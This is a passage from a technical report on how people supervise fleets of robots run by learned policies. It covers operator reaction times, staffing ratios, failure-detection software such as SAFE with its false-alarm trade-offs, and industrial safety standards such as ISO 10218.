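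Most participants, especially novices, preferred that the robot ask for help. That would spare them the judgment they were worst at, provided the robot can detect its own failure.

### What monitoring displays can add

A wall of video feeds shows every robot, but a person can look closely at only one feed at a time. If an operator looks at 12 feeds in turn for two seconds each, a full cycle takes 24 seconds. When one robot makes a mistake that is visible for one second, the operator has a (2 + 1) / 24, or 12.5%, chance of looking at its feed at some point during that second. If a robot stalls for half a minute, the operator will look at its feed at least once. Video walls are therefore better suited to slow failures, though the operator still has to recognize the problem during a short look.

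Evaluations often measure whether operators like a display, not whether it helps them catch more failures. *Exploration into the Needs and Requirements of the Remote Driver* describes a prototype by Kettwich and colleagues that has video, a map and a separate screen for disturbances. Thirteen people from German public transport control centers rated it positively, but their ratings do not show how quickly they would notice a vehicle in trouble.

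The evidence for alerts is stronger. Sound and vibration work even when a person is looking elsewhere, which probably explains most of the 1.41-second advantage that Zhang and colleagues found. But an alert still depends on software detecting the problem, and people learn to ignore it if false alarms are frequent.

Replaying the last few seconds can give a remote operator missing context. In Austin, an earlier image might have shown the school bus before passing cars blocked the view. There seems to be little direct evidence on how much replay improves decisions. Watching the last ten seconds at double speed also takes five seconds, which is acceptable if the robot has stopped but too long if it is about to hit something.

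Showing a robot's intended motion could warn the person watching before the robot moves. The tunnel study's display showed the planned path on a three-dimensional map, along with camera images and the robot's status. Every participant had this display, so the study cannot show how much it helped, but some still sent the robot into a narrow tunnel where it would struggle. Such a display can also warn only as far ahead as the plan extends. GR00T N1's action chunks cover about an eighth of a second, so showing them would give the person almost no time to react. A longer warning would require a separate prediction of the arm's motion over the next few seconds, which could be wrong.

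### An arm that will hit something in one second

Suppose a picking arm starts a wrong movement and will hit a person's hand in one second. The table shows roughly how long a remote operator would need to stop it, if the arm takes 0.2 seconds to stop and the network delay is 0.15 seconds each way, about the median for Waymo's US centers.

| Step | Beside the arm, watching it | Remote, watching it | Remote, watching another arm when an alarm sounds |
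|---|---|---|---|
| Image or alarm reaches the person | 0 s | 0.15 s | 0.15 s |
| Noticing | 0.3 s | 0.3 s | 1.0 s |
| Understanding | 0.25 s | 0.25 s | 0.8 s |
| Deciding | 0.15 s | 0.15 s | 0.3 s |
| Pressing the stop button | 0.15 s | 0.15 s | 0.15 s |
| Command reaches the arm | 0 s | 0.15 s | 0.15 s |
| Arm stops | 0.2 s | 0.2 s | 0.2 s |
| **Total** | **1.05 s** | **1.35 s** | **2.75 s** |

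The division into steps is a guess, but the human totals match measurements. The human steps add up to 2.25 seconds in the last column, which is the average for urgent takeovers. They add up to 0.85 seconds in the first two columns, and Zhang and colleagues cite an experiment in which people took an average of 0.87 seconds (standard deviation 0.24) to brake for a conspicuous red stop sign.

If reaction times followed a normal distribution with those values, a watcher beside the arm would stop it in time in about 39% of cases and a remote watcher in about 6%. To succeed 99% of the time, the watcher beside the arm would need about 1.6 seconds and the remote watcher about 1.9. A finger already on a button may be faster than a foot moving to a brake. But the danger may be harder to recognize than a red stop sign, because an arm about to hit a hand may at first look like it is reaching for a bottle.

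Running the arm at half speed would give the person watching it two seconds to react instead of one, enough for an attentive person beside it to prevent most obvious collisions. It would also roughly halve the arm's output. That may be worthwhile while a policy is new, but it is a lot of output to give up permanently to make a human watcher effective.

The driving experiments and the arm example suggest rough limits for each kind of supervision:

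| Time from first visible sign to harm | Who could prevent it |
|---|---|
| Under 1 second | No human watcher reliably |
| 1 to 2 seconds | A person watching that one robot with a finger on the stop button, some of the time |
| 2 to 5 seconds | The same person, usually, if the danger is obvious |
| 5 to 15 seconds | A person nearby who is doing something else, if an alarm sounds |
| Longer, or the robot has safely stopped | A remote operator who looks after several robots |

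A watcher cannot guard against some hazards, however slowly they develop. A gripper can crush an object without visibly changing its movement, and a person can approach an arm from outside the camera's view. One watcher also cannot stop two arms in the same second unless a single button stops both. For these hazards, and for anything that happens in less than about a second, the robot needs protection that works without human attention, such as a barrier, a limit on force or speed, or a sensor that stops the arm directly.

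## Two operators for twelve robots: supervising policies that are still learning

A laboratory robot arm that drops a test tube can stop and wait, so nobody has to react within a second and a few people can look after many arms. In HELP, a system that Zhai and colleagues at Shanghai AI Laboratory described in July 2026, two people supervise twelve robots whose policy is still learning. Their corrections keep the work going and become training data. If each round of training removes some failures, the same two people might eventually supervise far more than twelve robots.

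### One person with a headset, one on the floor

The teleoperator sits in one place with a virtual-reality headset and takes over robots remotely. The floor operator walks among the robots, watches them work, presses a key when one needs a takeover, and puts the objects back after each attempt.

The main reason for the split is that skilled teleoperators take a long time to train, so it would be wasteful to have them walk between stations picking up test tubes. Teleoperators also vary a lot in skill. In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, the study of 96 robots, six teleoperators each packed a phone 20 times by remote control, and their success rates ranged from 25% to 95%.

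The floor operator needs less training but watches the policy for hours and learns where it fails. They can then set up the scenes in which it fails most often, so the teleoperator spends more of their time on useful corrections. Experience also makes people better at helping the robot. When Jiang and colleagues tested people with a tunnel robot, experts steered it away from the place where it had failed, while less experienced people often sent it on detours.

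Zhai and colleagues did not compare this arrangement with two people who each do both jobs for six robots. Those two people would lose time walking and switching between jobs, but either could take over a robot. With a single teleoperator, a second robot in trouble has to wait even if the floor operator has nothing to do.

### The states of a robot during a takeover

Each robot is always in one of four states:

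| State | What starts it | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | The server sends new actions | Carries out the policy's action chunks |
| Takeover | The floor operator presses a key, or software predicts a failure | Deletes its remaining planned actions and waits |
| Human control | The headset's signal reaches the robot | Follows the teleoperator's commands |
| Reset | The floor operator or software ends the attempt | Stops and locks while the floor operator restores the scene |

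The takeover state keeps the policy from moving the arm while the teleoperator is still busy with another robot. Meanwhile, the software notifies the teleoperator and switches the headset to the waiting robot's cameras. The teleoperator then finishes the attempt instead of handing control back to the policy halfway. This takes longer than a brief correction, but it gives the policy a complete example of how to get from the mistake to the finished task.

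If the headset's commands briefly stop arriving, the policy generates movements that fit the commands that did arrive. A new command always overrides these movements, and the robot holds its pose if the gap lasts too long.

### What two rounds of corrections achieved

The robots learned four laboratory tasks: putting a beaker in a refrigerator, loading a plate into a measuring instrument, moving four test tubes between racks, and setting up a beaker on a magnetic stirrer. A dropped object or a spill counted as a failure even if the robot recovered. The stirrer task took one round of corrections and the others took two.

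| Task | Success rate | Completed tasks per hour | Human corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refrigerator | 20% → 80% | 10 → 42 | 443 |
| Plate | 30% → 90% | 13 → 42 | 302 |
| Test tubes | 35% → 95% | 14 → 37 | 652 |
| Stirrer | 55% → 90% | 66 → 112 | 230 |

Throughput rose by a factor of 1.7 to 4.2. The success rates are all multiples of 5%, which is consistent with 20 trials each. With so few trials, chance could easily move a rate by ten points, but the gains are too large for chance to explain.

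The hourly figures closely match the success rate multiplied by the number of attempts that fit into an hour. For the refrigerator, where an attempt takes 67 seconds, that is 0.80 × 3,600 / 67 = 43. The figures thus leave out resets and the time a robot waits for a person, so twelve supervised robots would complete less than twelve times the hourly figure.

After the first round, the robots succeeded more often but worked more slowly. The average time for the test tubes rose from 93 to 105 seconds. A correction begins after a mistake, so it teaches the robot to recover from the mistake rather than to avoid it. *Mulligan* (Ankile, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that drops an object on the way. The correction teaches it to pick the object up again, but the more important lesson is to carry it without dropping it. In *Mulligan*, the operator therefore puts the objects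 back and demonstrates the whole task. HELP instead uses software to cut the robots' own attempts into segments, keep those that make progress or recover from an error, and discard the rest. After the second round, the average time for the test tubes was 93 seconds again.

Zhai and colleagues define human efficiency as the improvement in success and throughput per unit of human labor and time. In their main comparison, however, the unit of labor is one correction. They trained two policies from the same starting point on the same corrections, and only one of them also learned from the selected segments:

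amplification = gain with corrections and segments / gain with corrections alone

In the second round of the plate task, success rose from 45% to 90% with the segments and from 45% to 60% without them, so the gain was three times as large with the segments. Over seven such comparisons, this ratio averaged about 2.2 for both success and throughput, so each correction contributed roughly twice as much with the segments. The same two people and twelve robots produced the data for both policies, so the comparison cannot show whether two is the right number of people for twelve robots. Zhai and colleagues don't report the operators' hours or the number of takeovers per robot-hour.

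More corrections will not remove every failure. The refrigerator task stayed at 80%, probably because of the camera's viewpoint and the mechanical design. Until engineers change those, people will have to handle the remaining failures.

### Which robot gets help first

In HELP, the floor operator mostly decides which robot gets the teleoperator. Hoque and colleagues had formulated that decision mathematically in 2022 with Fleet-DAgger. They looked for a rule for assigning people to robots that achieves the most per unit of human effort.

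Each free operator goes to the robot with the highest priority score, which the software updates at every time step. An operator who is resetting a robot finishes the reset before moving on, and a teleoperator stays with a robot for a minimum time to avoid switching back and forth between robots. A robot with a score of zero gets no help, even if an operator is free.

Hoque and colleagues propose a scoring rule that gives priority first to robots that cannot continue, then to robots whose policy is uncertain about the next action, and then to robots that are likely to get stuck soon. Early in training, the rule leaves stuck robots where they are. A poor policy would soon get them stuck again, so people's time is better spent demonstrating what to do.

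To compare rules, they defined a return on human effort:

return = (people / robots) × successes / (1 + time people spend helping)

With 100 simulated robots and 10 supervisors, their rule achieved up to 8.8 times the return of the alternatives. But the supervisors were programs with perfect information about every situation and no delay in switching between robots. With two human supervisors and four real arms pushing blocks, the advantage was small. One reason is that people choose arbitrarily between equally good pushes, so a policy trained on their choices appears uncertain in situations where it needs no help.

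A company cannot use this measure to decide how many people to employ. It counts the time operators spend helping robots but not the time they spend waiting. It also multiplies the result by the number of operators, so going from ten to twenty would double the return even if the new ones never helped. The measure is useful for comparing rules when the staff and the fleet stay the same.

In Scaled Autonomy (2019), Swamy and colleagues learned the priority rule from the operator instead of writing it themselves. Their model gives each robot a score and assumes that people choose robots with these probabilities:

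probability of choosing robot A = e^(score of A) / sum of e^(score) over all robots

If three robots score 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities that the operator will help them are 67%, 24% and 9%. The software adjusts the scoring until it fits the choices an operator made with four robots, then applies it to twelve. Comparing robots matters because an operator who helps robot A has shown only that A seemed more urgent than robot B, not that B was fine. In simulation, the model matched the operator's true preference 79% of the time, compared with 32% for a simpler model that treated every unchosen robot as fine.

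In a pilot study, the software only highlighted the robot it recommended. This confused people, so the final version switched them to that robot automatically. The learned preferences differed from person to person, partly because each person had trained a policy with its own weak points. Such software learns from poor choices as well as good ones, so a company should train it on the choices of experienced operators.

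### Ninety-six robots without new corrections

HELP needs a skilled teleoperator in every round. *Learning from Fleet Experience*, from October 2026, tested whether robots could keep improving without one. People first taught the robots five tasks through demonstrations and corrections, which raised average success from 36% to 81%. The robots then practiced without corrections, and the policy learned by copying their successful attempts. When an attempt failed, software took up to three seconds of recording from just before the end, found similar moments in successful attempts, and trained the policy on those moments more often.

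Average success rose to 97%, with individual tasks ranging from 93.3% for assembling a stool to 99.2% for arranging flowers. Each task's figure comes from 120 trials on two robots that had not been used in training. Only the phone-packing task used all 96 robots, while the others used 16 or 32.

The method works poorly with a small fleet. The phone-packing policy started this stage at 79% success, and further learning with four robots lowered that to 51%. With eight robots it reached 71%, and it improved on the starting point only with 16 or more. A small fleet may not produce enough successes to cover the ways in which the policy fails. Human corrections showed nearly the opposite pattern on the stool task, giving 80% success with eight robots and 63% with 16, possibly because people could not monitor the larger group well. A company with a few robots therefore still needs teleoperators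 for further training, while one with dozens on the same task may be able to stop using them once the policy is fairly good.

During the 96-robot run, operators still had to mark every attempt as a success or a failure, reset the scene and watch for safety problems. The fleet finished about 24 attempts a minute. If labeling and resetting took 30 seconds per attempt, that work alone would keep 12 people busy, though the study does not give the actual number of operators. On average, 65 of the 96 robots were moving at any moment. Equipment faults explain about one of the other 31, and most of the rest were probably waiting for a reset or in the middle of one. The whole fleet stopped for an hour while the operators had lunch.

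The equipment had 30 faults on 22 robots in just under seven hours of operation. Some began together, and counting those as one event gives one every 22 minutes. Computing and network problems caused 19 of the faults, and hardware problems caused nine, one of which lasted 72 minutes. Each robot had a fault about once every 22 hours of operation, or once every three eight-hour shifts.

These faults took up only 1.3% of the robots' time, because the software restarted the affected robot and let the others continue. When the researchers replayed the day's records as if every fault had stopped the whole fleet for five minutes, the number of completed attempts fell by 14%.

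### Whether fewer failures mean more robots per operator

In the same study, people controlled the robots for 58% of the recorded time while first correcting the phone-packing policy, and for 4.5% in data collected later. On the stool-assembly task, their share fell from 56% to 21%. At the later rates, a teleoperator who never rested could cover 22 phone-packing robots but fewer than five stool-assembling ones. The true improvement is smaller, because the later recordings include failed attempts (19% for the phone and 38% for the stool), while the earlier ones include only successes.

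How much this helps with staffing depends on who prepares the next attempt. Suppose 96 phone-packing robots make 24 attempts a minute, each failure takes a person two minutes to resolve, and nobody should be busy more than 70% of the time.

| Work people do | Staff at 79% success | Staff at 98% success |
|---|---|---|
| Resolve failures only | 15 (6 robots each) | 2 (48 robots each) |
| Resolve failures and spend 30 seconds on every reset | 32 (3 robots each) | 19 (5 robots each) |

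The upper row describes a factory where a conveyor brings the next box and better learning cuts the staff from 15 to two. In a training laboratory, someone has to restore every scene, so most of the work remains however good the policy becomes. HELP has this problem too. By the fan-out formula, one floor operator could keep twelve robots working on HELP's slowest task, the test tubes, only if each reset took less than nine seconds.

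At 98% success, equipment faults create more work than the policy's failures. The policy's failures would occupy 0.8 people on average, while the faults would occupy up to 1.2 if each one kept a technician busy until the robot was running again. At that rate, one technician could look after at most 80 robots, however much the policy improved.

Takeovers are also worthwhile less often when the policy is good. The six teleoperators packed the phone correctly in 75% of their attempts, while the trained policy did so in 98%. An operator who takes over such a robot too readily will probably make the result worse. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people with teleoperation experience supervised simulated robots and mostly stepped in when progress stalled. Their action was better than the robot's in only 52% to 70% of corrections, so a policy that copies every correction equally will learn some of the operators'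 mistakes.

Companies can also reduce failures by changing the workplace. In one example from Ankile and colleagues, a policy succeeded 86% of the time, and 95% of its failures came from a quarter of the possible starting positions. It therefore failed in about 53% of attempts from those positions and about 1% from the others. A guide rail that kept objects out of the difficult positions would remove most of the need for help without further training.

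During training, it makes sense to place objects where the policy has failed before and in positions it has not yet tried, as Ankile and colleagues had operators do. Combined with a model that scores possible actions, this raised final success rates on three real tasks by 10 to 34 percentage points over ordinary corrections. Such placements can also make the intervention rate much higher in training than it would be for the same policy at work.

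### New tasks and new sites

A policy that rarely needs help at one station may need it constantly at another. In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, corrections collected on a single robot lowered the policy's success on other robots of the same model from 63% to 2% on the stool task and from 16% to 1% at plugging in a phone charger. On two easier tasks, such corrections raised success, from 36% to 86% for arranging flowers and from 65% to 77% for folding a shirt. The researchers suspect that on the harder tasks the policy had adapted to one robot's surroundings and one operator's habits. A wider range of object positions can also lower success. Ankile and colleagues report that an existing training method with human interventions reached 94% success in simulation when objects started within a narrow range, but 2% when the range was broad.

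Training on many tasks at once may make such changes easier. In *Learning while Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained one policy on 16 two-armed robots that did eight tasks, from restocking shelves to making tea. Its average success rate reached 95%, typically after a few hours of practice on the real robots. If other companies can repeat this, a new task might need close supervision for days rather than months. But Wang and colleagues expect deployed robots to keep encountering new objects, new users and rare failures, so some learning under human supervision would continue indefinitely.

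Learning at a new site can increase the need for help at an old one. Zhai and colleagues warn that training only on the newest data often makes a policy worse in other settings, so they mix in older data. A company that sends one updated policy to all its sites should therefore keep extra operators on duty until it has checked the intervention rate at each site.

The average number of robots per operator then depends on how fast the fleet is growing. Suppose that 50 of a company's 1,000 robots are at new sites and need one operator for every six, as in HELP, while the other 950 need one for every 48. The new robots need nine operators and the established ones 20, so a twentieth of the fleet needs almost a third of the operators. If 100 of the robots were at new sites, the company would need 36 operators instead of 29, even though its policy had not become worse.

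## Software that detects failures and calls a person

In HELP, one person on the floor watches twelve robots. One operator cannot watch 48 robots that way, so a fleet with that ratio needs software that detects failures and calls someone. The simplest failure detector is a timer. If an arm usually packs a phone in 50 seconds and is still working after 90, it is probably stuck. But a timer cannot detect that an arm has dropped a bottle if the arm carries on at its normal pace. Researchers train detectors to catch such failures.

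### How SAFE turns a policy's features into a score

As a VLA computes a movement, it produces long lists of numbers called internal features. The detector in *SAFE* reads these features from the VLA's last layer. *SAFE* plots the features of π0-FAST, a variant of π0, on ten simulated tasks. Features from failing runs fell in the same region of the plot, whatever the task. In one run, the features entered that region when the robot dropped a pot. The features therefore seem to contain a general sign of failure, although nobody trained the policy to recognize one.

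A network with only two layers converts the features at each step into a number p between 0 and 1. The failure score is the running total:

score at step t = p₁ + p₂ + … + p_t

A second version replaces the sum with a network that keeps a memory of earlier steps. The network learns to give failed runs high scores and successful runs low ones, using a single success or failure label for each run. Training typically takes less than a minute, and the detector adds less than a millisecond to each step.

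### What the alarm threshold guarantees

The score also rises during successful runs, so a fixed threshold would be too strict late in a run or too loose early on. SAFE sets a threshold that changes over time using conformal prediction, a method that calibrates on past runs to limit false alarms. The developer first chooses an acceptable false-alarm rate, α, and collects successful runs. Some of these runs supply the average score at each step and its usual spread. For each of the others, the software finds the largest rise above the average, measured in units of that spread. It then sets a multiplier q that only a share α of these rises exceed:

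threshold at step t = average score at t + q × spread at t

Suppose 19 runs remain for this last stage and α is 5%. The software sets q to the largest of the 19 rises. If a new successful run comes from the same source, each of the 20 runs is equally likely to have the largest rise. The new run therefore has a 1 in 20 chance of crossing the threshold. In general:

probability that a successful run triggers an alarm at any step ≤ α

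This holds if the new run and the calibration runs are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the runs is equally likely. The probability is an average over possible calibration sets, so a particular set of 19 runs can produce a higher rate. Stricter limits require more runs, at least 99 for 1% and 999 for 0.1%.

The guarantee does not cover the share of failures that the detector catches or the probability that a given alarm is true. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) proves the same kind of guarantee for its detector and points out that guaranteeing a limit on missed failures would require examples of failures.

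The assumption fails whenever new runs differ systematically from the calibration runs, for example because of a new bottle design, different lighting or a reworded instruction. When the SAFE researchers calibrated on familiar tasks and tested on new ones, false alarms exceeded the chosen rate in three of five tests. Römer and colleagues aimed for false-alarm rates between 1% and 10% but got 16% on average in tests that included altered objects and starting positions.

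A new version of the policy can also break the detector, because retraining changes the policy's internal features. A fleet that updates its policy every week may therefore need a new detector and a new set of successful runs each time.

### Accuracy and detection time on new tasks

On tasks left out of its training, the better version of SAFE averaged 0.78 in simulation, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. On a real arm it scored 0.87 on familiar tasks but only 0.64 on new ones. A result of 0.64 means that, given one failed run and one successful run, SAFE gives the failed run the higher failure score 64% of the time. The researchers suspect that the 13 real tasks were too varied for their failures to look alike. A company that adds a task will probably need to collect failures on it before relying on the detector.

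To judge the timing of the alarms, people watched recordings of the failed runs and marked when they would have taken over. With α set to 15%, the detector often raised the alarm before that point. In one simulated test, it flagged 40% of the failures right after the first step. The robot had hardly moved by then, so the detector was probably responding to difficult starting scenes rather than mistakes. That could be useful if someone can rearrange the objects before the robot continues. In other failed runs, the people saw nothing wrong until time ran out, and no detector is likely to catch those failures early.

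### What later detectors add

SAFE treats every step of a failed run as a failure, including the good steps before the mistake. *FailureSpot* (Ma, Liu and Zhu, 2026) trains a detector to find when the failure begins. The detector first learns from warning signs in the robot's planned movements, such as consecutive action chunks that disagree or movements that shrink to almost nothing. People then mark the moment of failure in about 15% of the training runs, the ones the detector is least certain about. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026) doesn't need people to mark this moment. It trains the detector so that the highest score in a failed run exceeds the highest score in a successful one, and so that scores are higher after their sharpest jump than before it.

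Knowing when and how a robot failed helps determine how urgently it needs a person. Ma and colleagues found that OpenVLA often stalled, π0 repeated failed grasps, and π0-FAST swung the arm widely. Only the wide swings clearly require an immediate stop.

*REAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) adds a prediction of what the next actions will lead to. One part of the detector estimates the risk from the current camera images. The other uses the planned actions to predict how the features of the scene will change, then estimates the risk in that future scene. An alarm sounds if either estimate crosses its threshold. When the researchers swapped in actions from a different run, the second part's accuracy dropped from 0.76 to 0.67, so it uses the actions as well as the scene. It predicted at most ten actions ahead in these tests, and longer horizons did not help. The detector does not read the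 policy's internal features, so it can be used with another policy. After training on OpenVLA, it scored 0.82 on π0, compared with 0.87 after training on π0 itself.

In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) keep SAFE's method but add runs with clutter, unfamiliar objects and reworded instructions to both training and calibration. This makes the detector more robust to the changes they anticipated, but they say it does not restore the formal guarantee under arbitrary changes.

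Römer and colleagues designed a detector for generative policies, which turn random noise into an action chunk and so can produce different movements from the same image. The detector needs no examples of failed runs. It raises an alarm only when both the images look unfamiliar and the policy's possible actions are widely scattered. Having several good options, such as passing an obstacle on the left or right, does not count as scatter. To measure scatter, the detector must generate many action chunks at each step. Liu and colleagues timed the method at 225 milliseconds, compared with 67 for the policy alone.

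The table gives a main result for each detector. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures that trigger an alarm and the share of successful runs that do not. The measures differ between rows, so only results within the same row are comparable.

| Source | Test | Result | SAFE in the same test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | Ranking of single steps, new simulated tasks, π0 | 0.91 | 0.77 |
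| Park and colleagues | Balanced accuracy, new tasks, two sets on a real arm | 0.91 and 0.97 | 0.80 and 0.88 |
| Liu and colleagues | Balanced accuracy, new simulated tasks, OpenVLA | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Rajaprakash and colleagues | Ranking of runs in changed real scenes, π0 and π0-FAST | 0.38 and 0.67 | 0.26 and 0.55 |
| Römer and colleagues | Five simulated and real tasks | 91% of failures caught, 35% false alarms | Not tested |

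The gains are uneven. Ma and colleagues found no improvement over SAFE on new tasks with OpenVLA. On the scale that Rajaprakash and colleagues use, a detector that always raises an alarm scores 0, not 0.5, so 0.38 does not mean worse than chance. But on another measure, which combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that are true, their detector scored 0.54 with π0 on the real robot, while one that raised an alarm on every run would have scored 0.73 because most of those runs failed.

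### Why most alarms are false when failures are rare

Suppose 1,000 picking arms each pack one bottle a minute, which makes 60,000 runs an hour, and 1% of them fail. A detector that catches 90% of the 600 failures gives 540 true alarms. If it also raises an alarm in 5% of the 59,400 successful runs, it gives 2,970 false ones:

share of alarms that are true = 540 / (540 + 2,970) = 15%

The next table shows the staffing this requires if a person takes two minutes to resolve a failure and 30 seconds to dismiss a false alarm, and nobody is busy more than 70% of the time. The last two rows use the rates Liu and colleagues measured in simulation with π0 and OpenVLA.

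| Failures caught | Successful runs that trigger an alarm | False alarms per hour | Alarms that are true | Operators on duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | 2,970 | 15% | 62 |
| 90% | 1% | 594 | 48% | 33 |
| 90% | 0.1% | 59 | 90% | 27 |
| 85% (π0) | 3.3% | 1,980 | 20% | 48 |
| 83% (OpenVLA) | 28% | 16,632 | 3% | 222 |

A high share of alarms in the π0 test were true (51 of 54) because 60 of the 150 runs failed. In a fleet where 1% of runs fail, only a fifth of the same detector's alarms would be true. A company therefore needs to adjust a published figure for alarm reliability to its own failure rate before relying on it.

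When the policy improves, an even larger share of the alarms is false. If only 0.1% of runs failed, the detector in the first row would give 54 true alarms an hour and almost 3,000 false ones. The robots would fail a tenth as often, but the company would still need 39 operators, down from 62. At that point, reducing false alarms would save far more work than improving the policy further.

False alarms also affect how people respond to true ones. Each of the 62 operators would get about 57 alarms an hour, about nine of them true. An operator who dismissed every alarm without looking would be right 85% of the time. If operators became hasty and dismissed one true alarm in five, the share of failures caught would fall from 90% to 72%. These studies provide little evidence of how large this effect would be. Liu and colleagues, for example, recorded the alarms in their real-robot trials but let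 the robot continue.

Requiring two warning signs instead of one reduces false alarms but misses more failures. In the OpenVLA test, Liu and colleagues' detector caught 62 of 75 failures when either of its parts could raise the alarm, with false alarms in 21 of 75 successful runs. When both parts had to agree, it caught 41 failures, with six false alarms. The stricter rule suits an arm whose boxes are inspected later, but the more sensitive rule may be worth the extra staff for an arm that handles glass or works near people.

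New conditions can produce many false alarms at once. If a new bottle design reached 100 of the arms and raised their false-alarm rate from 5% to 30%, the operators would get 1,500 extra alarms an hour. Dismissing them would keep another 12 or 13 people busy, even if the policy handled the new bottle perfectly.

### Whether the warning comes early enough

Liu and colleagues compared the time of each alarm with the start of the failure, which an AI model estimated from the recordings. They report the difference as a share of the run. The table converts it to seconds for a one-minute task.

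| Detector | OpenVLA | π0 |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 4.9 s before | 2.7 s before |
| SAFE | 3.0 s after | 1.1 s after |
| Römer and colleagues | 29 s after | 11 s after |

These are averages over the failures that each detector caught. SAFE looks worse here than in its own test, partly because that test gave the detector more time. When a robot froze or kept missing its grasp, the people labeling the runs waited a few seconds or a few attempts before marking the run as failing.

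Drivers take over in 2.25 seconds on average in urgent situations, so a warning of three to five seconds could be enough for someone who is already watching the robot. It is too short for a remote operator who has to switch to an unfamiliar robot. Many warnings will also be shorter than the average warning.

For a picking arm, the solution is to let the alarm stop the arm directly and have a person look at it afterward. The alarm then only has to precede the failure by more than the arm's stopping time, a fraction of a second. False alarms would reduce production, however. If each of the 2,970 false alarms stopped an arm for 40 seconds, including ten seconds of waiting for an operator, an average of 33 of the 1,000 arms would be stopped unnecessarily. That is probably acceptable in a warehouse. A humanoid carrying a crate cannot simply freeze, so its detector needs to give enough warning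 for a controlled movement.

### General AI models as first-line supervisors

A general AI model that understands images could do some of the monitoring. A company could give it the camera feed and ask whether the task is going well, without training a detector for each policy. Park and colleagues tried this with Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, a small, openly available model. Its balanced accuracy was 0.71, compared with 0.84 for their own detector, and it took 2.3 seconds per step, while their detector took a thousandth of a second. A larger or newer model might be more accurate, but probably not faster on the same hardware.

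Training on robot data narrows the gap. Liu and colleagues adapted RoboMeter, a model trained on many robot recordings to judge progress, to the runs in their own tests. It scored 0.74 with OpenVLA and 0.83 with π0, almost the same as the camera-only part of their detector, but took 109 milliseconds per judgment, compared with 10.

A slow model may be more useful for checking alarms than for watching every robot. At 2.3 seconds per check, continuous watching would require a graphics processor for each of the 1,000 arms, whereas three processors could check each of the 3,510 hourly alarms once. Suppose the model judged 71% of both true and false alarms correctly, and its errors were independent of the detector's. It would cut false alarms from 2,970 to about 855 an hour and the staff needed from 62 to 29. But it would also dismiss 156 true alarms an hour, raising the number of missed failures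 from 60 to 216. A model with this accuracy could rank the alarms by urgency, but it should not dismiss them on its own.

The supervisor's errors may also be correlated with the policy's, because VLAs start from models much like the general ones that would supervise them. If neither can detect the edge of a clear plastic bottle, the policy may drop the bottle and the supervisor may report no failure. Similarly, a detector that reads the policy's own features cannot detect a slipping bottle if the slip leaves those features unchanged.

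Neither Park and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues tested directly whether a general model shares the policy's blind spots. Liu and colleagues do report failed runs that RoboMeter rated as progressing well, and their counts show how much the misses of two related monitors can overlap. In the OpenVLA test, one part of their detector missed 17 of 75 failures and the other missed 30. If the misses were independent, about 17 × 30 / 75 = 7 failures would have been missed by both parts, but 13 were. With π0, nine failures were missed by both, where four would be expected if the misses were independent. The two parts share learned features, which could explain the overlap, but some failures may be hard for any monitor to detect.

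A company can make the same comparison before it relies on a second monitor. If the overlap is large, another camera angle or a different kind of sensor may add more than a better AI model. For instance, a scale under the shipping box would reveal a missing bottle even if every camera-based monitor missed it.

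## Robots in factories and homes: barriers, stop functions and remote operators

A failure detector can alert a person, but nobody can respond in time if an arm is about to hit someone. Factories solved this problem for conventional robots long before learned policies existed, by keeping people out of the robot's reach or installing equipment that stops or slows the robot when someone comes near. The same equipment works when a learned policy controls the arm. It works badly for a humanoid that has to keep moving to stay upright, and people won't install safety fences in their homes.

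### Protection that does not depend on a watcher

ISO 10218 is the main international safety standard for industrial robots. Part 1 covers the robot and Part 2 covers its installation. RoboticsTomorrow's *Updated ISO 10218* (2025) announced the standard's first major revision since 2011, which took nearly eight years. According to Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content*, the revision incorporates ISO/TS 15066, previously a separate document on people and robots that share a workspace.

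The simplest protection is a fence with an interlock that stops the arm when someone opens the gate. Where a gate would be in the way, a light curtain, which is a row of beams across the opening, stops the arm when someone breaks a beam. Engineers call this automatic halt a protective stop, whereas an emergency stop usually needs a person to press a button.

Speed and separation monitoring can replace the fence. Scanners measure the distance to the nearest person, and the arm slows down and then stops as the person approaches. In simplified form, the installer calculates the distance at which the arm must begin to stop as follows:

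minimum distance = distance the person covers before the arm stands still + distance the arm covers before it stands still + safety margin

The standards assume that people walk at 1.6 meters per second. Suppose the scanner needs 0.1 seconds to detect someone and the arm needs another 0.2 seconds to brake from 1 meter per second. The person covers 1.6 × 0.3 = 0.48 meters. The arm covers 0.1 meters before it starts braking and another 0.1 while it brakes. The minimum distance is therefore 0.68 meters plus a margin for measurement errors and an outstretched hand. In the earlier example, stopping a robot took 2.75 seconds when the remote operator was watching another robot. If stopping the arm depended on such an operator, the person could walk 4.4 meters in that time.

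Limits on force allow a robot to touch people but keep the contact from causing injury. They differ by body part, and ISO/TS 15066 gave 140 newtons for a hand clamped against a surface and 65 newtons for the face. An arm that stays within such limits has to move slowly, particularly with a heavy load, so a company that uses them instead of a fence loses some output.

These protections limit the harm whatever the policy does, because the policy does not control them. It only sends movement commands, and a separate safety system stops the arm when someone opens a gate or the arm exceeds a limit. A policy that mistakes a hand for a bottle can still command a movement toward it, but opening the gate will already have stopped the arm. The EU's Machinery Regulation (consolidated text, EUR-Lex, 2026) protects this separation. It requires a machine that learns to stay within its defined task and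 movement space, and bars both the machine and its operators from changing safety settings in a way that could create a hazard.

The bound is only as reliable as the installer's assumptions about what the arm handles. An arm that is safe with an empty gripper can still cut someone if it holds a knife. ELE Times' *The Revised Industrial Robot Safety Standard* explains that the ISO working group avoids the word "cobot" for this reason, since only the application, not the robot itself, can be collaborative. This probably matters more for learned policies than for programmed ones. A vision-language-action model may be able to pick up objects that the risk assessment didn't cover, so the company has to restrict which objects reach the robot or repeat the assessment when the objects change.

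The regulation also requires emergency stop devices to back up other protection, not replace it. A person watching with a stop button therefore cannot be the main safeguard, and the reaction times also suggest that they shouldn't be.

### Work that a fence cannot check

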